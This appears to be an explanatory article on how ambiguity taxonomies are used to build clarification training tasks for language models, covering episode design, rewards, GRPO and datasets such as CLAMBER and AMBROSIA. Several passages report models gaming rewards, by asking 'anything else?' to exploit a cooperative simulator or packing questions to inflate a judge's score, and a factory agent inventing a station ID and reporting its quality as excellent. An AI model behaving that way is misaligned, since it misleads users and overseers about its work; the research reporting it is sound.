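# Ambiguity taxonomies used to generate clarification training tasks

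## What is a clarification training task, and why sort ambiguity into categories?

A clarification training task teaches a language model to ask about unclear requests before acting on them. The builder starts with a complete request, makes it unclear in a chosen way, and hides the original. The model then asks a simulated user questions, and its score depends on how much of the original it recovers. To decide what to blur or remove, builders often use a taxonomy of underspecified requests, which is a fixed list of categories such as words with two meanings, missing dates, or unstated budgets.

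Researchers build these tasks because current models rarely ask clarifying questions. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, analysed 5,000 queries to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. They also made complete queries vague and gave them to seven models. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, asking a question on 10.8% of the vaguest versions, while the small Qwen3-8B asked on 1.6%. Larger models had no consistent advantage.

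### Ambiguity and missing information

An underspecified request does not settle what the user wants. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally. A user with a goal θ types a query q, and the query is underspecified when q does not determine θ, so that anyone who sees only q must spread their belief over several possible goals. Nearly every request is underspecified to some degree by this definition, and what matters is whether the missing information changes the result. The researchers also ran a classifier over 600 queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and rated more than 23% of them severely underspecified, meaning that a good answer was hard to give without the missing facts.

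A request is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct readings, and it is missing information if it has one reading but lacks something needed to carry it out correctly. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of software agents, includes both kinds of request, made from the same tasks. In one original task, the user asks for the number of lines in a file. In the ambiguous version, the user asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, which could mean several things. In the version with missing information, the user names the file but doesn't say what to produce from it.

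A model can spot an ambiguous word by reading the request carefully, but to notice that nobody mentioned a budget, it must know that bookings of this sort usually have one. The line between ambiguous wording and missing information is not always clear. Zhang and colleagues class "help me work on this text" as ambiguous between translating and summarising, yet they produce such requests by removing the verb, so the problem could equally be called missing information.

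Usage also varies between papers. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) and *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserve "underspecification" for missing information and treat ambiguity as separate. A broader sense that covers both suits training better, because the same question-and-answer exercise works for both.

### Why models guess

The usual explanation is how developers train assistants. Human annotators read a conversation, compare several candidates for the next reply and mark the one they prefer, and the developer then adjusts the model towards the preferred replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that annotators who see only one turn favour a complete answer, even a presumptuous one, over a clarifying question whose result they cannot see. Herlihy and colleagues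 made the same argument formally. Training of this kind maximises the expected utility U(θ, q, a) of a single reply a, while the user cares about the utility of the whole conversation. The benefit of a clarifying question comes one turn later, so U(θ, q, a) does not include it.

Both groups conjectured this, but the 2024 paper on future turns also tested it. It simulated the user's answer and the model's next reply, then marked as preferred whichever opening reply led to the right result. This labelling gave a small improvement. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trained this way scored 4 to 5% better on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answers, than the same models trained on ordinary one-turn preferences.

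In a 2026 result from Zhang and colleagues, an instruction encouraging questions raised the asking rate of Qwen3.5-27B from 1.6% to 38.4% on queries with a vague intent. They read this as proof of a suppressed ability, but the same instruction made the model ask on 42.8% of complete queries, so it had not become better at telling when a question was needed. Asking when the request is already clear, or when the needed facts are already known, is called over-asking. A training task has to discourage both over-asking and guessing.

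An agent can guess with or without recognising that a request leaves something out. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, the agents mostly went ahead with no sign that they had recognised the gap. When they did recognise it, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

### One episode, from request to reward

An episode is one training task. It consists of an unclear request, a hidden intent, the dialogue that follows and a reward. The hidden intent is the full request, which the builder hides from the model. Suppose the full request is "Book a table for the nine of us in the design team on Friday 18 December, at no more than €40 a head, somewhere that can feed two vegans." The model receives only "Book a table for the team on Friday." The sender writes this on Thursday 10 December and belongs to both the design team and a larger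 product team. The builder stores the withheld details as a checklist, which some papers call a rubric.

| Withheld item | Value in the hidden intent | How the short request falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Design, not product | Ambiguity |
| Date | 18 December, not 11 December | Ambiguity |
| Party size | Nine | Missing information |
| Budget | At most €40 a head | Missing information |
| Diet | Two vegans | Missing information |

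A user simulator, usually a second language model, plays the customer. It is given the hidden intent and told to answer only what the trained model asks. If the model asks how many people are coming, the simulator replies "nine", which reveals one item on the checklist. Asking what colour the tablecloth should be reveals nothing. The simulator in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) replies "That is irrelevant" to any question it cannot answer from its background notes.

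"Is there anything else you would like to tell me?" is a more troublesome kind of useless question, because a cooperative simulator will answer it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the researchers first trained against a cooperative simulator, which revealed the next piece of the hidden goal whenever the model asked such a question. The model soon asked little else, so they switched to a stricter simulator for training. In the restaurant episode, a strict simulator would reply that it has nothing to add.

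Some questions are useless because the agent already has the answer. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives phone agents a record of the user's past activity, along with requests such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The record shows which restaurant is the usual one, so asking about it is over-asking. The record doesn't include the time or the party size, so only the user can supply them.

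When the model stops asking, it writes its booking order, and a judge (again a language model, as a rule) compares the order with the checklist. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use the plainest form of reward:

reward = withheld items that the final result gets right ÷ all withheld items

An order with the right team, date and party size but no budget or diet scores 3/5, or 0.6. A lucky guess counts as much as an answer from the user, so the researchers also measured how many details the model recovered without asking. Their tasks were image descriptions with up to 15 details removed. When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it could not ask, it recovered 14.8% before and 13.6% after, so nearly all of the gain came from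 asking questions.

The restaurant checklist omits the booking time. A model that asked "What time?" would get no useful reply and no credit, even though every restaurant booking needs a time. The checklist determines which questions count as good, and a builder who works from categories will tend to list what the categories cover. The simulated user is also more cooperative than most people. Zhang and colleagues note that theirs never gives a partial answer or changes the subject, and they expect their gains to be an upper bound.

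### How the model learns from episodes

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects finished dialogues and trains the model to predict the assistant's words in them. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the calculation is the same as in the model's original training on text, except that it skips the user's side of the conversation. Studies that used this method to teach clarification have had conflicting results. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on clarification dialogues, and afterwards neither asked any questions on a test about financial tables. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model on their highest-scoring dialogues, and it asked questions on more than 80% of vague queries and 6.4% of complete ones. Both the models and the examples differed between the two studies, so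 the results do not show which caused the difference in behavior.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require example answers. The model tries the task, a reward scores the attempt, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. The builder can write the desired behaviour into the reward. Li and colleagues add 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous request, and subtract 0.3 when it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. After this training, their larger model asked on 87.3% of ambiguous questions and 26.0% of clear ones. However, a model will exploit any gap in the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training against a learned judge of good conversation, in which the model began putting several questions into one reply. The judge's scores kept rising while performance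 on an outside test fell. A checklist is harder to exploit, though the "anything else?" episode shows that the model can exploit the simulator instead.

Li and colleagues, Pranav M R and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues all train their models with some version of group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the procedure compares each attempt with the group. For attempt i with reward r_i, the advantage is

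A_i = (r_i − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four attempts at the booking recover none, one, three and four of the five items. Their rewards are 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.4. The last two attempts score above the mean, so the update makes their questions more likely and the behaviour in the first two less likely. Pranav M R and colleagues run 32 attempts per task and subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, a common variant. In either version, if every attempt earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A category so hard that no attempt ever recovers the item would therefore contribute nothing to training, however many episodes the builder supplied.

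### What a taxonomy is for

One reason builders use a taxonomy is to decide what to remove from a task description. Pu and colleagues have a language model split the description into pieces and label each as a goal, constraint, input or context. A generator then deletes one or two pieces. Builders can also choose what to remove without a taxonomy. Pranav M R and colleagues pick the details to hide at random, with important details more likely to be picked. But the mix of missing details then depends on the source texts.

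Each episode also keeps its category as a label, so researchers can see differences between categories that an average could hide. In *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues found that unclear goals often kept agents from finishing, whereas agents given unclear constraints finished almost as often as usual but broke the user's rules along the way. A completion rate alone would not have shown those violations.

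Labels also let the builder set the category mix, which is the share of the training set in each category. In a balanced mix, the shares are equal. Pu and colleagues do something similar with severity. For one part of their benchmark, they aimed for 40% of tasks to be ones that agents always fail without the removed information, 30% to be ones where results vary, and 30% to be ones where agents can work out the missing information. A builder of training data could set the shares of dates, budgets and unclear references the same way.

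The remaining questions are which categories models handle worst, both in conversation and when they act, and whether the mix of categories in training changes what a model learns about asking. For example, would a model trained mostly on requests with a missing party size also ask which team a user means? Recent benchmarks provide direct evidence on the first question. Few experiments have varied the mix while holding the rest of the training fixed, so most claims about the second are inferences.

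## Which ambiguities lie in the wording of a request?

A request can be ambiguous because a word has two meanings (lexical ambiguity), an expression could refer to two things (referential ambiguity), a phrase could belong to two parts of the sentence (attachment ambiguity), or it is unclear how much of the sentence a word such as "every" or "not" applies to (scope ambiguity).

| Category | Request | Readings | Question that separates them |
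|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | "Order a new mouse for the lab." | A computer mouse, or an animal | "A computer mouse or a live one?" |
| Referential | "Tell Ana that Beth has moved the meeting, and send her the agenda." | Ana gets the agenda, or Beth does | "Should the agenda go to Ana or to Beth?" |
| Attachment | "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget." | The budget applies to both genres, or only to thrillers | "Does the budget apply to both genres?" |
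| Scope | "Every reviewer should read a paper." | Each reads some paper, or all read the same one | "Should they all read the same paper?" |

The film request and its question come from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025).

Lexical ambiguity is easy to spot when a word's meanings are unrelated, as with "bat", but harder when they are related. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ambiguity* (2011) points out, a person can be in therapy, in Florida or in the Mafia, and it is hard to tell whether "in" has several meanings or one very general one. Names can also be ambiguous, as when a film and its remake share a title.

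In referential ambiguity, the words are clear, but a pronoun or description could refer to more than one person or thing. "The team" and "Friday" in the restaurant booking were both examples. Earlier messages often rule out one of the candidates, so a task builder has to check that both are still possible.

Syntactic ambiguity occurs when the same words can be grouped in more than one way, and attachment ambiguity is the most common example. Brackets show the two possible groupings in the film request. A database query for (horror OR thriller) AND budget = 20 returns only films with that budget, while a query for horror OR (thriller AND budget = 20) returns every horror film, regardless of budget.

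### Scope

Scope ambiguity arises when a sentence has two quantifiers or operators and either could apply to the part that contains the other. In logical notation, ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", → means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". Leaving "should" aside, "Every reviewer should read a paper" has these readings:

Papers may differ: ∀r (Reviewer(r) → ∃p (Paper(p) ∧ Reads(r, p)))

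Same paper for all: ∃p (Paper(p) ∧ ∀r (Reviewer(r) → Reads(r, p)))

Suppose a conference chair with eight reviewers and eight submissions sends this request to an assistant. If the papers may differ, the assistant can send each reviewer a different submission. If the chair wants everyone to get the same paper, the assistant has to find out which one and send it to all eight reviewers.

The same-paper formula implies the other one, because if all eight reviewers read one paper, each of them has read a paper. Sending everyone the same submission would make both formulas true, but it would leave seven submissions unread when the chair wanted all of them reviewed. A builder who trains on this sentence should store the intended allocation as the hidden intent, since a judge that checked only the formula would always accept the single-paper plan.

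Quantifiers have surface scope when they apply in the order in which they appear, and inverse scope when that order is reversed. In "Every reviewer read a paper", surface scope means that the reviewers may have read different papers. English speakers generally prefer surface scope, according to research reviewed in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025). A model could therefore do fairly well by always assuming surface scope, so a training set needs episodes in which that assumption is wrong.

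Negation can also create scope ambiguity. LibreTexts' *Scope ambiguities*, part of a linguistics textbook, quotes the complaint "All external storage devices are not being detected as drives." This could mean that the computer detects none of the devices or only some of them. A support assistant would need to ask which, because a single faulty device and a faulty port need different repairs.

However, a sentence with two scope words does not always have two readings. *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities* notes that "Who met everybody?" lacks the inverse reading, so anyone who builds tasks by filling templates with quantifiers has to check that each sentence is ambiguous.

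### Vagueness

A vague word has one meaning with unclear boundaries. If a user asks for "a cheap hotel near the station", some hotels will be neither clearly cheap nor clearly not cheap, and such borderline cases are the usual sign of vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "bald" as an example of a word that is vague but not ambiguous, and "bat" as one that is ambiguous but not obviously vague. A good question about an ambiguous word offers a choice between readings, but for a vague word the assistant has to ask for a limit, such as "What is the most you would pay per night?", and the builder has to put a number into the hidden intent.

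An expression can also be merely general, which means that it leaves out information but is not ambiguous, because it has only one meaning. Someone who plans to visit "one of my sisters" has not said which sister. Similarly, an order of filet mignon may not specify cooked or raw, but a waiter would assume cooked and a butcher would assume raw, without needing to ask.

Definitions of ambiguity, vagueness and generality vary. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, and some linguists call general expressions vague. A benchmark score for "vague" requests may therefore reflect borderline cases in one dataset and general terms in another.

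### The CLAMBER taxonomy

*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) combines several existing datasets into a benchmark of 12,134 queries. It uses "ambiguous" for any query that should prompt a clarifying question, whatever the reason, so the term is close to "underspecified". Its taxonomy has three dimensions: epistemic misalignment, where the query conflicts with what the model knows or infers; linguistic ambiguity, which lies in the wording; and aleatoric output, where the query is well formed but the answer depends on a missing detail.

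| Dimension | Category | Example | Source datasets | Ambiguous queries | Clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic misalignment | Unfamiliar | "Find the price of Samsung Chromecast." | ALCUNA | 684 | 547 |
| Epistemic misalignment | Contradiction | A sorting task whose examples fit two rules | AmbiTask | 600 | 600 |
| Linguistic ambiguity | Lexical | "Tell me about the source of Nile." | AmbER, AmbiPun | 815 | 921 |
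| Linguistic ambiguity | Semantic | "When did he land on the moon?" | AmbiCoref | 400 | 400 |
| Aleatoric output | Whom | "Suggest me some gifts for my mother." | AmbigQA, Dolly | 762 | 3,884, shared by all four |
| Aleatoric output | When | "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" | AmbigQA, Dolly | 779 | Shared |
| Aleatoric output | Where | "Tell me how to reach New York." | AmbigQA, Dolly | 487 | Shared |
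| Aleatoric output | What | "Real name of gwen stacy in spiderman?" | AmbigQA, Dolly | 1,255 | Shared |

In the Chromecast example, the user may have confused two brands, since Chromecast is a Google product. The unfamiliar category uses ALCUNA, whose entities are invented and so can't have appeared in any model's training data. *Source of the Nile* is also the name of a board game. In the contradiction category, a model is shown "The critic is in the restaurant" labelled X and "The butterfly is in the river" labelled Y, then has to label a boar in a theatre. The boar gets a Y if X stands for humans, but an X if it stands for indoor places.

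Only the lexical and semantic categories concern the wording of the query, and together they hold about a fifth of the items. Zhang, Qin and colleagues define the semantic category as a lack of context that leaves a sentence open to several interpretations. But all of its items come from AmbiCoref, a collection of sentences with unclear pronouns, so a score in this category measures only referential ambiguity.

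The researchers left out syntactic and pragmatic ambiguity because they considered both uncommon in information retrieval. A sentence is pragmatically ambiguous when its literal meaning is clear but the speaker's purpose is not. "Can you book the 9:40 train?" could be an instruction to book or a question about whether seats are available. The omission is reasonable for a test of search queries, but less so for an assistant that carries out instructions. If a user writes the syntactically ambiguous request "Cancel my call with Ana and my lunch with Beth on Friday", an assistant that attaches "on Friday" only to the lunch may cancel the wrong call.

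### What the 2024 models could detect

Zhang, Qin and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), all long since superseded. For each query the model had to decide whether to answer or to ask a clarifying question. These are the percentages of correct decisions when the model first reasoned in writing, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Category | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT |
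|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 52.3 | 50.8 | 55.3 |
| Contradiction | 67.8 | 67.5 | 42.5 |
| Lexical | 56.5 | 53.0 | 74.0 |
| Semantic (pronouns) | 52.3 | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| Whom | 36.2 | 21.8 | 64.4 |
| When | 36.9 | 21.8 | 64.0 |
| Where | 38.2 | 21.9 | 63.3 |
| What | 37.2 | 22.2 | 65.7 |

Half of the test queries in the first four rows were ambiguous, so random guessing would score 50%. No model did much better than that on pronouns. Reasoning in writing raised ChatGPT's score on words with several meanings from 53.5% to 74.0%, but made no real difference on pronouns (54.5% without it, 54.0% with it).

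The last four rows cannot be compared with the others. For each of these categories, the researchers tested the models on 200 ambiguous queries and the same 800 clear ones, so a model that never asked for clarification would have scored about 80%. ChatGPT scored lower, even though the researchers describe its performance on aleatoric output as excellent. Llama 2 70B scored about 22% because it classified nearly every query as ambiguous. These results do not show that missing information was easier to detect than unclear wording.

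Even when ChatGPT correctly classified a query as needing clarification, the question it generated was often unhelpful. One test query was "What is the impact of being thrown?", where "thrown" could mean hurled through the air or confused. ChatGPT responded with "Being thrown in what context or situation?", which leaves the user to work out what is unclear. A better question would have named the two meanings.

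### Minimal pairs and ambiguous names

To build a training episode from an ambiguous request, a builder needs to store at least two interpretations of it and choose one as the hidden intent. A clear version of the same request is also useful, because training can then penalise the model for asking questions when the request is already clear.

*AmbiCoref* (Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar, 2023) puts ambiguous and clear sentences in minimal pairs, which differ as little as possible. In "Abby told Brittney that she upset Courtney", "she" could be Abby or Brittney. If the verb is "hugged" instead of "upset", "she" is Abby. The dataset has 968 ambiguous and 962 clear sentences. *Correct-Detect* (2025) describes its four groups, each of which relies on a different property of verbs. In one, the verb describes a transfer, and the direction of the transfer indicates whom the pronoun means. Both sentences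 in a pair contain a pronoun and more than one candidate referent, so a model can't earn its reward by asking whenever it sees "she".

Yuan and colleagues checked the pairs with human readers, who were less sure of the referent in the ambiguous sentences. This is a difference of degree, and some items are doubtful as training material. For example, CLAMBER labels "Matthew bought Joshua a pizza after he asked for more food" ambiguous, but many readers would assume that Joshua asked, since that explains why Matthew bought the pizza. Training on this sentence would reward a model for asking a question that most people would find unnecessary.

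For lexical ambiguity, Zhang, Qin and colleagues collected 500 names from AmbER that each refer to several things, and 500 punning words from AmbiPun. They gave GPT-4 each name or word with its meanings, and it wrote an ambiguous query, a clarifying question and a clear version of the query. A builder can turn these into an episode just by choosing which meaning the simulated user has in mind. But if the user means the board game of that name in half of the episodes about the source of the Nile, the model will learn to ask a question that almost nobody interested in the river would welcome. The builder could avoid this by choosing each meaning about as often as real users intend it, though they would first have to estimate those frequencies.

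### AmbiEnt

Two other datasets cover scope and attachment. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, introduced AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 pairs of English sentences. Because listing every reading of a sentence can be impractical, the researchers count a pair as ambiguous if different readings change whether one sentence supports or contradicts the other. "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" if it means they are married to each other, but not if it only means that each has a spouse. About 35% of the pairs are ambiguous, and for these the dataset includes a rewrite for each reading.

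Examples of syntactic ambiguity include "more interesting seminars", which can mean a larger number of interesting seminars or seminars that are more interesting. An example of scope ambiguity is "The novel has not been banned in many schools", which can mean that many schools have not banned the novel or that not many schools have banned it.

Liu and colleagues classified a sample of 100 ambiguous pairs from AmbiEnt as 44.8% pragmatic, 20.0% lexical, 8.6% syntactic, 7.6% scopal and 2.9% referential, with the rest figurative or other. The kinds of ambiguity that CLAMBER omits make up about 60% of the sample, while unclear reference, the only kind in CLAMBER's semantic category, makes up about 3%. Real requests may well have a different distribution, because most of AmbiEnt's sentences are machine-written and modelled on examples that annotators had disagreed about.

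The researchers also asked nine crowdworkers to judge each ambiguous pair. Agreement was 0.12 on the original sentences and 0.67 on the rewritten ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the workers saw a list of possible readings, on average 93.7% of them accepted all the correct ones. People can evidently recognise both readings when shown them, but the experiment did not test whether they would notice the second one unprompted. GPT-4, the strongest model of 2023, had to write the readings itself, and human judges accepted 32% of its attempts.

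AmbiEnt is still used for testing. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) uses it to check whether estimates of a model's uncertainty rise when the input is ambiguous. AmbiEnt is less suitable for training. Liu and colleagues considered it too small to split off a training set, and its sentences are statements, so anyone building clarification tasks would have to turn them into requests first.

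### AMBROSIA

*AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) defines a database question as ambiguous if it fits at least two queries that return different results from the given database. For example, "What activities does each gym offer?" could mean the classes that all the gyms share, or a separate list for each gym. If the gyms have no class in common, the first reading returns nothing, and a sensible assistant would ignore it.

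To keep both readings alive, Saparina and Lapata built databases to fit the ambiguity:

1. A language model proposed entities and relations of the right shape, such as several gyms that all offer yoga. The researchers kept 47% of its proposals.
2. The model wrote code to create and fill the tables, and the researchers removed databases that looked unnatural.
3. The researchers ran the query for each reading, to make sure that the results were different and none was empty.
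4. Human annotators wrote the ambiguous question and a clear version of each reading.

The benchmark has 846 databases and 501 questions on scope, 362 on attachment and 414 on what Saparina and Lapata call vagueness. A typical vague question is "Who issued CD Special?", asked of a database that lists both banks and their branches. Philosophers would call this question general rather than vague, because it has no borderline cases.

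AMBROSIA is well suited to training episodes. One reading of a request can serve as the hidden intent, and the simulated user can answer from the unambiguous version of the request that matches it. Running the model's query then determines the reward, so no language model is needed as a judge.

The 2024 results already showed that models consistently favor certain readings. Llama 3 70B, the best model at finding multiple readings, recovered 41.5% of them for scope ambiguities and 12.7% for attachment ambiguities. Coding skill explains part of the gap, because the model also scored only 24.0% on unambiguous attachment questions, against 90.4% for scope. But of the attachment readings it got right, 98.2% applied the modifier to both items, as when a budget covers both genres. Human readers may not share such a strong preference. In *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*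 (2023), people had no overall preference about where to attach prepositional phrases, although the sentences were different. A model that always attaches modifiers the same way would often misread what people mean without showing any doubt.

Saparina and Lapata (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to list the readings of a question and write a query for each. On ambiguous questions, the reward was the share of valid readings that the model covered. On clear questions, it was the share of the model's queries that were correct, so invented readings lowered the reward. Before training, the model found every reading for 3.8% of AMBROSIA's ambiguous test questions. After training, it did so for 74.1%, compared with 16.0% for GPT-5.4, which had no such training.

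This model was trained only to list readings, but the researchers also tested how its lists affect clarifying questions. They had the untrained model ask a clarifying question, simulated every answer a user might give, and counted how often the model then arrived at all the valid queries. It succeeded on 8.4% of the ambiguous questions when it worked alone, 6.1% when it first received its own list of readings, and 59.5% when it first received the trained model's list. For ambiguous wording, finding the readings seems to be harder than phrasing the clarifying question.

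### How people handle unclear references

In all of these datasets, the expected response to an ambiguous request is a question, but people often respond without asking one. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examines 100 dialogues from a building game in Minecraft, in which an architect who can see the target structure gives instructions to a builder who places the blocks. Experts had marked the ambiguous references. The researchers gave several language models the same conversations up to those points and compared the models' replies with what the human players did.

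In 16 cases, the unclear expression referred to an object or place in the game, such as "the red end" of a row of blocks. The human builders never asked which one the architect meant. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question in five of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 8B in three. Another 24 expressions, such as "that", referred unclearly to something in the conversation, and only one was even close to a later clarification question.

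Often the ambiguity made no difference. When an architect said "that's perfect", the builder didn't need to know exactly what "that" covered. In other cases the builders acted on a guess and then checked it with a question such as "like that?". Sometimes this caused extra work, as when a builder misinterpreted "the previous one" in an architect's instruction and had to correct the structure. A model given the same instruction asked a question that offered both interpretations.

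The comparison is small, and one person judged which questions were relevant. The prompt also called for a question whenever an instruction might be unclear, which probably led to more questions. Madge and colleagues did not measure whether the models' questions would have improved the result.

Still, the findings complicate training models on unclear references. Human dialogues like these contain almost no clarifying questions for a model to imitate, so supervised fine-tuning would need artificial examples. In reinforcement learning, a reward like the one from Li and colleagues would have penalised the human builders in all 16 cases for not asking. Training on many such episodes could produce a model that interrupts far more often than a person would.

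The human players' habits, however, may suit only tasks where mistakes are easy to fix, such as moving a misplaced block. Nobody can recall a confidential agenda after it has gone to the wrong person. A task designer could record how much harm a wrong reading would do in each episode, and reward a question only when the readings lead to different results and the mistake would be hard to undo. Where the action is reversible, the designer could also reward acting first and then asking "like that?" These are inferences from the dialogues, as Madge and colleagues did not train any models.

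The players asked 182 clarification questions in the 100 dialogues. Most concerned details the architect had left out, such as the colour of the blocks or the direction of a row. A training set modelled on what people ask about would therefore contain many more episodes with missing information than with unclear pronouns.

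## What can be missing when the wording is clear?

A request can have only one reading and still lack something the agent needs. A missing parameter is a value a tool or procedure requires, such as the time for an alarm. An unstated goal is a further result the user wants. An unstated constraint is a limit on how the agent may do the task, such as a budget or a forbidden action. An unstated preference makes one acceptable result better than another for this user. "Book a table for the team on Friday" could leave out all four kinds of information, even when everyone knows which team and which Friday.

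| Category | What is absent | Does the request show a gap? | Is there a sensible default? | Could the user answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | The party size | Yes, the booking form has an empty required field | Sometimes, such as the size of the team | Yes, in a word |
| Unstated goal | The team should also get a calendar invitation | No, a booked table looks like the whole job | Doing only what the user asked for | Yes, if the question mentions invitations |
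| Unstated constraint | At most €40 a head | Only to someone who knows that team meals usually have a budget | Often, such as what the team spent last time | Yes, but it may seem too obvious to mention |
| Unstated preference | A quiet room, if possible | Only once several restaurants qualify | Any restaurant within the constraints | Sometimes only after seeing the options |

The category of a missing detail depends partly on the tools. If the booking form had a field for the maximum price, the €40 limit would be a parameter, and omitting it would leave that field empty. Taxonomies also differ in which categories they distinguish. The four labels in *LHAW*, for example, include goals and constraints but not preferences.

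### Missing parameters

An agent acts through tools, which are functions such as "book a table" or "fill the fuel tank". Each tool has a schema, a description that a program can read. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) defines a schema as the tool's name, its parameters, the values each parameter can take, and which parameters are required. An ordinary program can find a missing required parameter by comparing the agent's proposed call with the schema, so no language model has to judge whether the request was clear. The method in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, rejects any call that lacks a required argument.

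Builders can use the same structure to make training data. In *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026), a language model receives a complete request, the tool calls that fulfill it, and a list of arguments to omit. It rewrites the request without those arguments, then writes the assistant's question and the user's answer.

However, a schema only shows whether the tool can run without a value, not whether the user has already settled the matter or cares about it. In an example from *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026), a user says "fill up my car" and the tool requires an amount of fuel. Qwen3-8B responds by asking how many litres, which the researchers count as correct. But most drivers who say "fill up" want a full tank, so an agent that could read the fuel gauge could work out the amount without asking.

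A schema check also can't catch a model that invents a plausible value. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory agent, built on Qwen3-32B, whose tools accepted any text as an identifier. When a user asked about quality problems at "the bonding station", the agent searched for BOND-1, a station that did not exist. The search returned nothing, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent. Across 72 tool calls with free-text parameters, the model made up 43% of the identifiers. The agent already had access to the correct data, so it should have looked the station up instead of asking the user for a code.

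One response is to forbid guessing. *CAST* (2026) trains tool-calling agents with a critic, a second model that checks each call. The critic treats an argument as made up unless the exact value appears in what the agent has observed, the domain rules or the tool descriptions, and its instructions rule out common sense and "typical defaults". Such a critic would have caught BOND-1. But if it applied this rule literally, it would also reject a date that the agent had worked out from "tomorrow", so training against it could encourage over-asking.

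### What people leave out when they use tools

In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied the mistakes people make when writing instructions for tools. They gave ten volunteers descriptions of 100 real tools and asked each to write one instruction per tool, for a total of 1,000. They sorted the flawed instructions into four problems, which became the basis of a benchmark called NoisyToolBench.

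| Problem | Share of flawed instructions | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing key information | 56.0% | "Set an alarm to wake me up", with no time | Ask for the value |
| Multiple references | 11.3% | A question about the director of "The Matrix", when there are several versions | Ask which one |
| Errors | 17.3% | A login request with a mistyped password | Ask for a correction |
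| Beyond the tools | 15.3% | A request that none of the available tools can carry out | Tell the user |

When people gave flawed instructions, they left out a parameter about five times as often as they used an ambiguous reference. The volunteers were graduates with experience of language models, and they could see the tool's description as they wrote. People who have never seen that description would probably leave out more.

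The last two problems are not underspecification, because the user's intention is clear. They still matter for training, as a model that has learned to ask for missing values may not recognise that a tool is missing. In *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, the researchers took the refuelling tool away from the same Qwen3-8B that had asked about litres. When asked to fill the tank and start the engine, it started the engine and never mentioned the fuel. Another model, xLAM-2-8b, tried to buy shares through an ordering tool that it no longer had. When the benchmark restored the tool on the next turn, the model placed the order again and created a duplicate. The user can't supply a missing tool, so a clarifying question would not help.

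### Choosing a question from the schema

Suri and colleagues use the schema to decide which question to ask, as well as whether to ask one. Their agent lists candidate tool calls and estimates the certainty of each by multiplying together one number per parameter. The number is 1 if the user has specified the parameter's value. Otherwise, it is 1/n if there are n possible values, or a small constant (0.0001 in their experiments) if the range of values is unlimited.

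One of their examples is "cancel my subscription". Suppose the user has three subscriptions, and the tool can either pause a subscription or end it permanently. There are then six possible calls, each with a certainty of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The value of a question q is the expected gain from knowing its answer:

EVPI(q) = Σ_m max_{c in C_m} π(c) − max_c π(c)

EVPI stands for expected value of perfect information, π(c) is the certainty of call c, and C_m is the set of calls that fit answer m. The question of which subscription the user means has three possible answers, so its value is 3 × 1/6 − 1/6 = 1/3. The question of whether to pause or end it has two, so its value is 2 × 1/6 − 1/6 = 1/6. The agent therefore asks about the subscription first. Once the user answers, two calls remain, each with a certainty of 1/2, and the value of the second question rises to 2 × 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2.

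To avoid repeating itself, the agent subtracts 0.5 from a question's score for each time it has already asked about the same parameter. It stops asking when the best remaining question scores less than a tenth of the certainty of the best call. If the user answers "whatever is easiest" when asked about pausing, the certainty of each of the two calls stays at 1/2. Asking again would score 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, so the agent carries out one of the calls.

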